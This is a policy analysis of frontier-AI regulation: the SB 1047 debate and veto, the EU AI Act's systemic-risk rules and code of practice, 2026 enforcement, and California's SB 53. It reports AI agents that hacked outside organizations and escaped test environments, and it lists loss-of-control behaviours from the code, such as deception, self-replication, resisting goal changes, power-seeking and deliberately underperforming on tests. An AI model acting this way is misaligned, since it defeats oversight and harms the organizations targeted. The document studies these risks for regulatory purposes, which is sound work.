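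Critics also feared that the bill would indirectly harm startups and universities that had no duties under it. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported that if Meta stopped publishing its best models because of liability, those that could not afford to train their own would lose access to them. The amendments did not remove this risk, but it mostly concerned future models, because Meta's largest open-weight model at the time, Llama 3.1-405B, was trained with well under 10^26 operations. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, continued to call for a veto on these grounds.

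### Did the bill apply to startups?

Andreessen Horowitz argued that the $100 million threshold would not protect startups, since several it had funded had raised more than that to train their models. But the bill counted only the computing cost of training a single model, and a startup's funding also pays for salaries, experiments and running the product. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) replied in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that training costs that high were out of reach for all but the largest startups.

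The firm predicted that the thresholds would soon cover many more models, and pointed out that at least three already exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations. But that threshold applied to fine-tuning a covered model, not to training a model from scratch. The firm was right that the computing power used in training was growing fast, by a factor of about four each year according to the estimate it cited. However, the bill also set a minimum training cost of $100 million, so it would have excluded models that falling prices had made cheaper than that to train.

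### Regulating the technology or its use

Andreessen Horowitz objected to regulating the developers of a technology instead of punishing people who misuse it. It argued that making biological weapons and carrying out large cyberattacks were already crimes, so the bill would add cost with little benefit. It also said that software companies had always been able to research and publish with almost no regulation until their products reached consumers.

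This objection described the bill accurately, since the final text did place duties on developers from before training began. Supporters replied that other industries already worked this way. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues compared AI with aircraft and medicines, whose makers have to prove safety before anyone gets hurt. Criminal law also does little to deter someone willing to die in an attack, and it doesn't require a company to find out whether its chatbot can help that person. The comparison with aircraft is limited, because engineers know much more about testing a wing for failure than anyone knows about testing a model for dangerous abilities. In June, Meta complained that the bill required companies to meet "standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Wiener answered that federal standards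 bodies had begun to draft them, and that waiting until standards were completely clear would mean never legislating.

Li also objected that the bill ignored harms such as bias and deepfakes. Wiener listed nine other bills on such issues then before the legislature, and said California normally addressed them one bill at a time.

### State or federal law

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill on August 21, the same day Anthropic sent its cautious approval. It supported the aim of safe development but argued that weapons risks were a matter of national security, which federal agencies had the expertise to handle. It also said that differing state laws would slow innovation and that engineers and companies might leave California. Lofgren and Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House of Representatives, also opposed the bill. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the August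 changes had improved the bill but still found "substantial problems" in its basic design.

Wiener answered that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was fair, since OpenAI's letter dealt almost entirely with who should regulate. Wiener also noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had in 2023 recommended government licences for powerful models, which would have been a heavier burden than anything in SB 1047. Anthropic agreed with OpenAI that the federal government might in theory be better placed to regulate, but doubted that Congress would act in time.

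The bill's final text gave way to any federal law that preempted it, and it required state guidance to be consistent with guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and NIST. OpenAI's argument that federal efforts were already under way became weaker five months after its letter, when Trump revoked the Biden executive order that the letter had praised as a landmark.

Andreessen Horowitz raised a narrower legal objection, which the amendments never addressed. The bill did not require developers to have any connection with California, so the firm said the bill would unlawfully regulate business in other states. Wiener and the four professors all described the bill as applying to companies that did business in California, but the final text's definition of a developer contains no such limit. A court might have interpreted the bill to include one, since courts usually presume that a state's laws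 do not apply outside its borders, but the veto came before anyone could bring a case. Adding the limit would have been easy and would have supported Wiener's argument that companies could not escape the rules by moving their headquarters.

### Newsom's veto

In the veto message, Newsom (2024) accepted much of Wiener's case, agreeing that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that a state law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. He objected that the bill used size to decide which models were dangerous, ignored how people used them, and lacked a basis in evidence about where the technology was heading. He did not adopt OpenAI's position that regulation should be left to the federal government, or the open-source developers' complaint about shutdowns.

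Newsom warned that small, specialized models might be as dangerous as the large ones, or more so, and that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". The bill did have this gap. Biden's order set a computing threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data, but SB 1047 had no equivalent. State officials could not have closed the gap later, because they could lower the bill's computing threshold but not its $100 million minimum training cost. That minimum was meant to reassure startups, but it exempted cheaper models however dangerous they were.

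But such a gap is a reason to cover more models, and Newsom also thought the bill covered too much. He objected that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, whether or not the setting was risky or the data sensitive. Regulating by setting suits an algorithm that decides who gets a loan, where the danger depends on the decision, better than it suits catastrophic misuse. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon could use the same general chatbot that other people use to write emails, so a law limited to high-risk settings might never reach it. The bill's requirements also varied with the risk, since a developer whose careful tests found no dangerous abilities would have needed fewer safeguards, though it would still have had to write a protocol and pay for audits.

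Size is therefore a crude measure of danger, but the bill used it only to decide which companies had to test their models. The test results would then determine what else was needed. In his veto message, Newsom did not propose another way to choose who should test. He asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science", and mentioned work by the US AI Safety Institute and state agencies. The professors had argued that the risks were probable enough to justify precautions now, even though their exact nature and timing were still uncertain. A duty to test would also have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted.

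After the veto, Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who supported the bill, described its safeguards as mostly a duty to have, publish and follow a safety policy. That understates the bill, which also required audits and prohibited unreasonably risky releases. Wiener said the veto left companies facing "no binding restrictions" from US policymakers, Legal Dive reported. Biden's order was still in force that September, but it did not restrict what companies could do.

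Newsom also announced a group of experts to propose new safeguards. According to Fortune (2024), Li, whose AI startup had raised $230 million, would lead the group. Its recommendations later helped shape SB 53, the narrower law that California adopted in 2025.

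## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the European Union already had a binding law on the most capable models. The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and applies directly in every member state. Most of it regulates uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The first proposal, in 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models, but legislators added them during the negotiations. These rules took effect on August 2, 2025, though the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them for another year. The Commission's AI Office supervises the companies that provide these models.

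### What counts as a systemic risk

The Act covers catastrophic misuse and loss of control under the broader heading of systemic risk, with no separate category for catastrophes. Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the model's reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. Unlike SB 1047's definition of critical harm, the Act's definition sets no minimum level of casualties or damage.

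The Act's recitals, introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the law but aren't binding, give examples of risks. Recital 110 mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that also appears in the Bletchley Declaration. It also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models, and models that interfere with critical infrastructure. The European Commission's question-and-answer document, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), lists easier development of chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models alongside discrimination and disinformation at scale.

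### Which models the rules cover

A model falls under the systemic-risk rules if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *Article 51* presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations in total. The European Commission can change that number as technology advances.

Under the Act, a model's provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The rule, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, also lets the Commission act on a model it was not notified about. Companies have to plan training on this scale, so they will often have to notify the Commission before training ends.

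When a provider notifies the Commission of its model, it can contest the presumption by arguing that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission explained the procedure in its July 2025 guidelines. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the argument must rest on the model's capabilities. A provider might therefore succeed if an expensive training run produced a mediocre model, but probably not by citing good safeguards on a powerful one, because safeguards do not change the underlying model's capabilities.

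The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission considers factors such as the model's size, its test results, the kinds of data it handles and its number of users. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having high market impact. The Commission's question-and-answer document also mentions scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks.

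This power partly addresses Newsom's complaint that size is a poor guide to danger. But it applies only to general-purpose models whose capabilities or impact equal those of the most advanced ones. A small model that only designs proteins would normally fall outside it, however useful the model might be to someone making a weapon.

### The duties in Article 55

All providers of general-purpose models have to document them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must:

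- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, release or use;
- track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and the machines it runs on against cyberattack.

The article, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, does not specify how much risk is tolerable, which tests a company must run or how many days it has to report an incident. Like SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, it sets a general standard that companies could have struggled to apply without further guidance. The Act therefore provided for a code of practice to fill in the detail until European standards bodies write formal technical standards.

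### How the code works

Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* over nine months, with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. The Commission published it on July 10, 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk.

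A signatory first writes a safety framework. For each model, it then identifies the risks, estimates how likely and how severe they are, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the company must repeat this cycle until every risk is acceptable.

Four risks are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists these possible sources:

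- misalignment with human intent or values;
- self-reasoning, meaning a model's ability to reason about itself and its situation;
- self-replication and self-improvement;
- deception;
- resistance to having its goals changed;
- power-seeking;
- creating or improving other AI models autonomously.

This is wider than Biden's order, which covered only evasion of control through deception or obfuscation. Unlike SB 1047's definition, it also doesn't depend on whether the model's conduct would be a crime if a person did it. A company must examine the danger before any harm occurs, considering the model's capabilities, its tendencies, and the tools and access it has, much as the international review that Bengio chaired looks at ability, tendency and opportunity. The code also tells companies to guard against a model deliberately doing badly on a test, since such a model would look safer than it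 is.

### The dispute over societal risks

The experts drafting the code shortened the list of risks that every company had to assess. A March 2025 draft made it optional for companies to consider many risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, protested to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, that a code could not narrow what legislators had agreed.

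The Act's wording gave them a good argument, because its definition names fundamental rights and society as a whole. But the definition also requires that the risk be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much weaker model can discriminate against job applicants. The final code was a compromise. Signatories must always assess the four named risks. They must also look for others, including risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, but have more discretion over which of those to examine in depth.

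### Risk tiers

A signatory divides each risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, to decide whether the risk is acceptable. For cyberattacks, a company might set a lower tier for a model that helps a skilled attacker work faster and a higher one for a model that can break into a well-defended network on its own. The tiers must be measurable, and each risk needs at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. METR (2025), a research group that tests models for dangerous abilities, published a template framework that uses such tiers and pairs each with the safeguards it requires.

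The company must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for abilities that users may discover later. If the risk is still unacceptable, it must take measures such as delaying the release or withdrawing the model. The Seoul commitments of 2024 took much the same approach, and the code keeps their main weakness, which is that each company sets its own limits on acceptable risk. Unlike the commitments, the code requires the company to send its framework, and a report on each model, to the AI Office. The company does not need the office's approval before releasing a model, but officials can challenge limits that look too lenient.

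### Mandatory outside evaluation

The code's drafters wanted outsiders, as well as providers, to test the models. Technology companies objected that this went beyond the Act, and the Act's text gave them a strong case. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models but does not require them to involve anyone else. Recital 114 mentions "internal or independent external testing", which suggests that legislators meant to leave the choice open. The argument for outside testing is that a company under pressure to release a model has a reason to cut short its search for problems.

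The final code requires outside evaluation, with two exceptions. A company can skip it if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe for the risk in question. It can also skip it if it searches early and publicly for qualified evaluators and finds none, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its results. The second exception could matter a great deal in a field with few qualified testers. After release, the company must give some independent researchers free access to the model and promise not to sue them for testing it in good faith.

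These outsiders evaluate the model itself, while the auditors in SB 1047 were to check whether the company was obeying the law.

### Incident deadlines

The code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed periods, which start when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
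| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying its own weights elsewhere | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

A company's first report can be incomplete. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The reports must cover the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. Signatories must also monitor the press, research papers and incident databases for harm they did not discover themselves.

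### What signing changes

The code is voluntary, but Article 55 binds every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether or not the provider signs. According to the text reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a signatory may rely on the code as evidence of compliance, while a company that follows neither the code nor a formal standard must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying.

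Signing also has practical benefits. The AI Office promised to focus on whether signatories kept their commitments, and to assume good faith in the first year if a company had not yet carried them all out. The Commission must also take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. However, it can still find that a signatory broke Article 55 if the company follows the code badly or if its model poses a risk that it failed to address.

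The code has more force than an ordinary voluntary pledge. A company can choose not to follow it, but must then persuade the EU's AI Office, which regards the code as adequate, that its own approach also complies with the Act.

### Open-weight and modified models

The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some paperwork if they publish the weights and let anyone use, change and share them. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* applies both its transparency chapter and its full safety and security chapter to open-source models with systemic risk.

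The EU's lower compute threshold made this a practical issue sooner than in California. Meta trained its open-weight model Llama 3.1-405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the EU threshold but well below SB 1047's. Providers of models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

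The Act does not ban the release of weights. However, some of its requirements are harder to meet once weights are released, because the provider can't monitor or recall the model, so the provider must do more of the work before release. The code exempts a company from protecting a model's weights against theft if a more capable model is already publicly available for download. The reasoning resembles the NTIA's marginal-risk test, since a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model.

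As a rough test, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a person who modifies someone else's model as a provider if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For Llama 3.1-405B, a third would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If the person cannot find or estimate the original figure, the test uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

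Very few modifications come close to either number, so the rule protects startups and researchers who adapt existing models. But stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model also usually takes very little computing power, so someone who does this would not become the model's provider under this test. When assessing the model, the original developer must consider that someone might remove its safeguards, but it can do little to prevent this after release. SB 1047 had the same problem and addressed it less clearly.

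### Meta, xAI and the request for a delay

On July 3, 2025, a week before the code appeared, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act's main obligations for two years. They said the rules were unclear and overlapping and would hurt Europe's ability to compete. The code was already two months late, so companies had only weeks to study it before their duties began. The next day, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said there would be no grace period and no pause.

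Most of the leading developers then signed the code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google warned when signing that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. Mistral signed even though it had asked for the delay.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote on July 18 that the code created legal uncertainties and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The Commission replied that Meta still had to obey the Act and might face closer scrutiny. Kaplan's complaint about scope has some merit when applied to outside evaluation. His complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because Meta now has to work out its own way of complying with Article 55 and cannot know in advance whether the AI Office will accept it.

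Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the code harmful to innovation and the copyright rules an overreach. For systemic risk, xAI is in the same legal position as the companies that signed the whole code, but it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The chapter on catastrophic risk was evidently not the only obstacle to wider agreement, and it was not the main one for xAI.

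In 2026 the EU gave the companies part of the delay they had asked for when it adopted the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the Act. The package postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese news service Yicai. It also banned AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. But it did not postpone enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's consolidated text of July 27, 2026 marks no change to Article 51, so the 10^25 presumption and the power to designate smaller models remain in place.

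### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers took effect on August 2, 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. SB 1047's caps on penalties were far lower, although the bill also allowed uncapped damages.

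The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a regulation that took effect on August 10, sets out the procedure for evaluating models and fining companies. Officials can ask for a model's source code and weights, and for at least as much access as the company's own employees have. They can make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what they are testing. In an emergency, they can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin, on a preliminary finding that the company has broken the law. A company facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose the fine.

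A small staff exercises these strong powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). In June, the Commission also appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 outside experts, according to its announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). On October 9, the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents.

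The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Andreas Mätzler wrote that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Virkkunen told Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission wanted to know how companies stopped people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company ignores a first request, the Commission can issue a second, and failing to answer that one can lead to a fine.

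In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organizations. Anthropic had disclosed that a model gained unauthorized access to three of them. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The office asked, among other things, whether the companies ran their models in environments the models could not escape.

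An investigation of this kind can precede formal proceedings, which can end in a fine. Press coverage up to early December mentions neither. Regnier had warned on September 11 that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*), but by early December it had not announced any recall.

The duty to report incidents has already caused friction. OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in but did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not reported the RubyGems incident (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Independent researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry, and they allege that the agents tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that the agents had used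 the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts.

It is less clear whether OpenAI broke the law. The Act requires reports of "serious incidents" but, as Euractiv observed, does not make clear how severe an incident must be. OpenAI may have read the duty narrowly. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), published in *Lawfare*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Under a narrow reading, officials would not receive reports of minor escapes that could warn them of a major one.

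### Does the Act cover models still in testing?

A more basic uncertainty is whether the AI Act covers the incidents at all, because they happened while companies were testing their models. The Act is largely a product-safety law, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over such testing.

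The Commission disagrees. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes it as saying that providers must deal with a model's systemic risks, including loss of control, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 supports this view because it covers risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use. If the exclusion covered every training run and test, the word "development" would have little effect.

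The exclusion has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. A model that escapes from a closed test environment and breaks into a real company's servers does not fit that definition well, because nobody intended it to operate outside that environment.

The Commission's position is stronger for a model the company later sells in the EU, or for a test version of one already on sale, than for a model used only inside the company. Even if the duties apply to a purely internal model, the power to restrict, withdraw or recall it would achieve little, because the company isn't offering it to anyone. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could also shut down the model and switch to another. He suggested that regulators instead specify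 precautions, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

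## California's SB 53: publish a safety framework and report incidents

A year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California adopted SB 53, a narrower law that relies on disclosure. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and requires every frontier developer to report certain incidents to the state. It does not set a safety standard that models must meet. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

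### The California report's case for transparency

The law grew out of the work of an expert group that Newsom announced when he vetoed SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li, a critic of that bill, led the group with Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The group published its conclusions on June 17, 2025, in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report argued that AI companies know more than anyone else about what their models can do and how dangerous they are, so good policy depends on making that knowledge available to others. It gave the tobacco industry, which concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer, as a cautionary example.

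The working group did not think disclosure was enough, because a company can present its own evidence misleadingly. Outsiders would have to check the companies' claims, an approach the group called "trust but verify". Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) lists third-party assessments among the report's main principles.

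*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes several of the group's more specific recommendations. The group recommended requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It suggested that whistleblower protection might cover dangers as well as violations of the law, since releasing a model in breach of a company's own safety policy may be legal. It also recommended that officials be able to change the thresholds that determine which models a law covers, and cautioned against using company size as a threshold, because small companies can build risky models. SB 53 adopted only some of this advice.

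### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Under the statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must involve a frontier model doing one of these things:

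- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Evading control is therefore not a catastrophic risk by itself. Suppose a model escapes from a test environment, copies files from another company's servers and causes $2 million in damage. It has evaded control and carried out a cyberattack, but the definition applies only if its conduct carried a foreseeable and material risk of harm on the much larger scale the definition sets. The definition doesn't require anyone to have been hurt, though. A developer faces a catastrophic risk if its tests show that an escaped model could plausibly shut down the equipment in a large hospital.

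The threshold also applies to a "single incident," so a thousand separate frauds costing $2 million each might not reach it, even though they would total $2 billion. A court might have to decide whether a coordinated campaign by many copies of a model counted as one incident.

SB 53 doubled SB 1047's damage threshold, added a numerical casualty threshold and dropped the catch-all category. It kept the earlier bill's problem of applying crimes that require intent, such as murder and theft, to a model, but its provisions on cyberattacks and evading control avoid this problem.

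The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A company therefore cannot defend a chatbot's weapons advice by pointing out that a rival's chatbot already gives it. This rule avoids the rising baseline that weakened NTIA's marginal-risk test.

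### Duties for all frontier developers and for large ones

SB 53 covers a frontier developer once it starts training a model that it intends to train with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the law's requirements apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

| | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
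|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
| Report on each new model it releases | Basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Risks from internal use | No duty | Send the state summaries of any assessments, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | The same |
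| Public statements | Nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk | Also nothing materially false or misleading about following the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation, and no contracts that silence them | Also an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty | None in the statute | Up to $1 million per violation |

The framework must explain how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, and how it uses third parties to check both. It must also cover the security of unreleased model weights, the response to incidents, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, security and public safety, but must describe what kind of material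 it removed and keep the unredacted version for five years.

A company must publish its report on a model when it releases the model to others, and the report can be the "system card" that many developers already publish. Publishing a model's weights counts as a release, but letting outsiders use the model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not. A company can therefore test a powerful model for months without publishing anything about it. The confidential summaries, which go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, are meant to cover this period.

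Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty. For a company just above the revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas the EU can fine a provider 3% of its turnover. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the statute sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

### Which incidents a developer must report

The statute recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

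- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a loss of control causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Injury to one person is enough to require a report in the first and third cases. But if a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, SB 53 would not require the developer to tell California. The EU's code requires signatories to report such a theft within five days. Deception is the only category that does not require harm, and it excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it.

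A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and can amend the report later. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports. The office can accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead, if that rule is at least as strict.

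The reports are confidential and exempt from California's public-records law. Starting in 2027, the office must produce an annual summary that does not identify the companies. The number of reports it has received is not yet public.

### Who counts as a whistleblower

SB 53 protects employees who report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This is a higher standard of proof than the usual one in civil cases.

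SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized the late amendments that narrowed eligibility. California's general whistleblower law still protects an engineer outside the safety team who reports that the company has broken SB 53. It doesn't protect one who reports a danger that breaks no law, which was the concern raised in the California report. The amendments also excluded contractors, who often test models for weaknesses.

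### What legislators removed

Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced on July 9, 2025 that SB 53 would include transparency rules based on the California report. Amendments on September 5 then cut the bill back to address opponents' concerns. The committee analysis lists the changes, including these:

| Earlier version | Final law |
|---|---|
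| Independent audits from 2030 | No audits |
| Heavier duties above $100 million in revenue | Heavier duties above $500 million |
| Attorney general could adjust which developers the law covers | Department of Technology recommends changes to the legislature |
| Penalties of up to $10 million | Penalties of up to $1 million |
| Public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models | Confidential summaries |
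| Some incidents reportable without actual harm | Most incidents reportable only after harm |

The amendments also merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk. The final definition therefore covers a model evading control only as a possible cause of mass harm. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, linked the bill's weakening to technology industry lobbying. The Senate approved the amended bill 29 to 8 on September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. It had passed an earlier version 37 to 0.

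Removing the audits took away much of the verification in "trust but verify". A company must describe in its framework how it uses third parties and state in its reports how far they were involved, but it can truthfully say that they were not involved at all. Without the attorney general's power over scope, the law's coverage can change only if legislators pass another bill.

### Disclosure without a duty to mitigate

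Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, called SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a model for federal law. It objects mainly that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already on the market. The law also gives officials no emergency powers and no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

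ARI adds that a company could declare in its framework that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. This may be an overstatement, because the statute defines a framework as a set of protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and a court might decide that a document without any protocols did not qualify. But weak protocols would qualify, and a company could replace any that it found inconvenient. The 30-day rule appears to let it release a model under weaker safeguards and explain the change afterwards.

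Supporters of the approach reply that nobody knows enough yet to write good technical rules. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* argues that disclosure can create the information that later policy will need. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the requirements as flexible enough for companies to fill in as they establish best practices. SB 53 also leaves existing legal duties in place. A person harmed by a carelessly released model could still sue for negligence, and might use the developer's published framework as evidence that the developer knew what precautions it should take.

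These replies justify letting companies choose their own safeguards, but not letting a company ignore a grave danger it has already found. SB 1047 would have addressed that case by prohibiting releases that posed an unreasonable risk, without prescribing particular safeguards. Newsom presented the compromise, SB 53, as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but ARI quotes him as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

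### Objections from industry

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed the September text unless legislators amended it further. In a joint letter reproduced in the committee analysis, they cited the California report's warning about company size and argued that a small developer could build a model as dangerous as a large developer's without having to publish a framework. This was a fair criticism of the revenue test, but extending the framework duty to small companies would have increased the burden that many other opponents complained about.

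The groups also feared that hackers or foreign governments would steal the confidential summaries from the Office of Emergency Services. The statute requires the office to restrict access to the summaries but sets no technical standard for protecting them. In their letter, the groups called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. But $1 million is the maximum, and the fine depends on the severity of the violation. The groups also said a company might not know all the facts within 15 days, but the law allows it to add them later.

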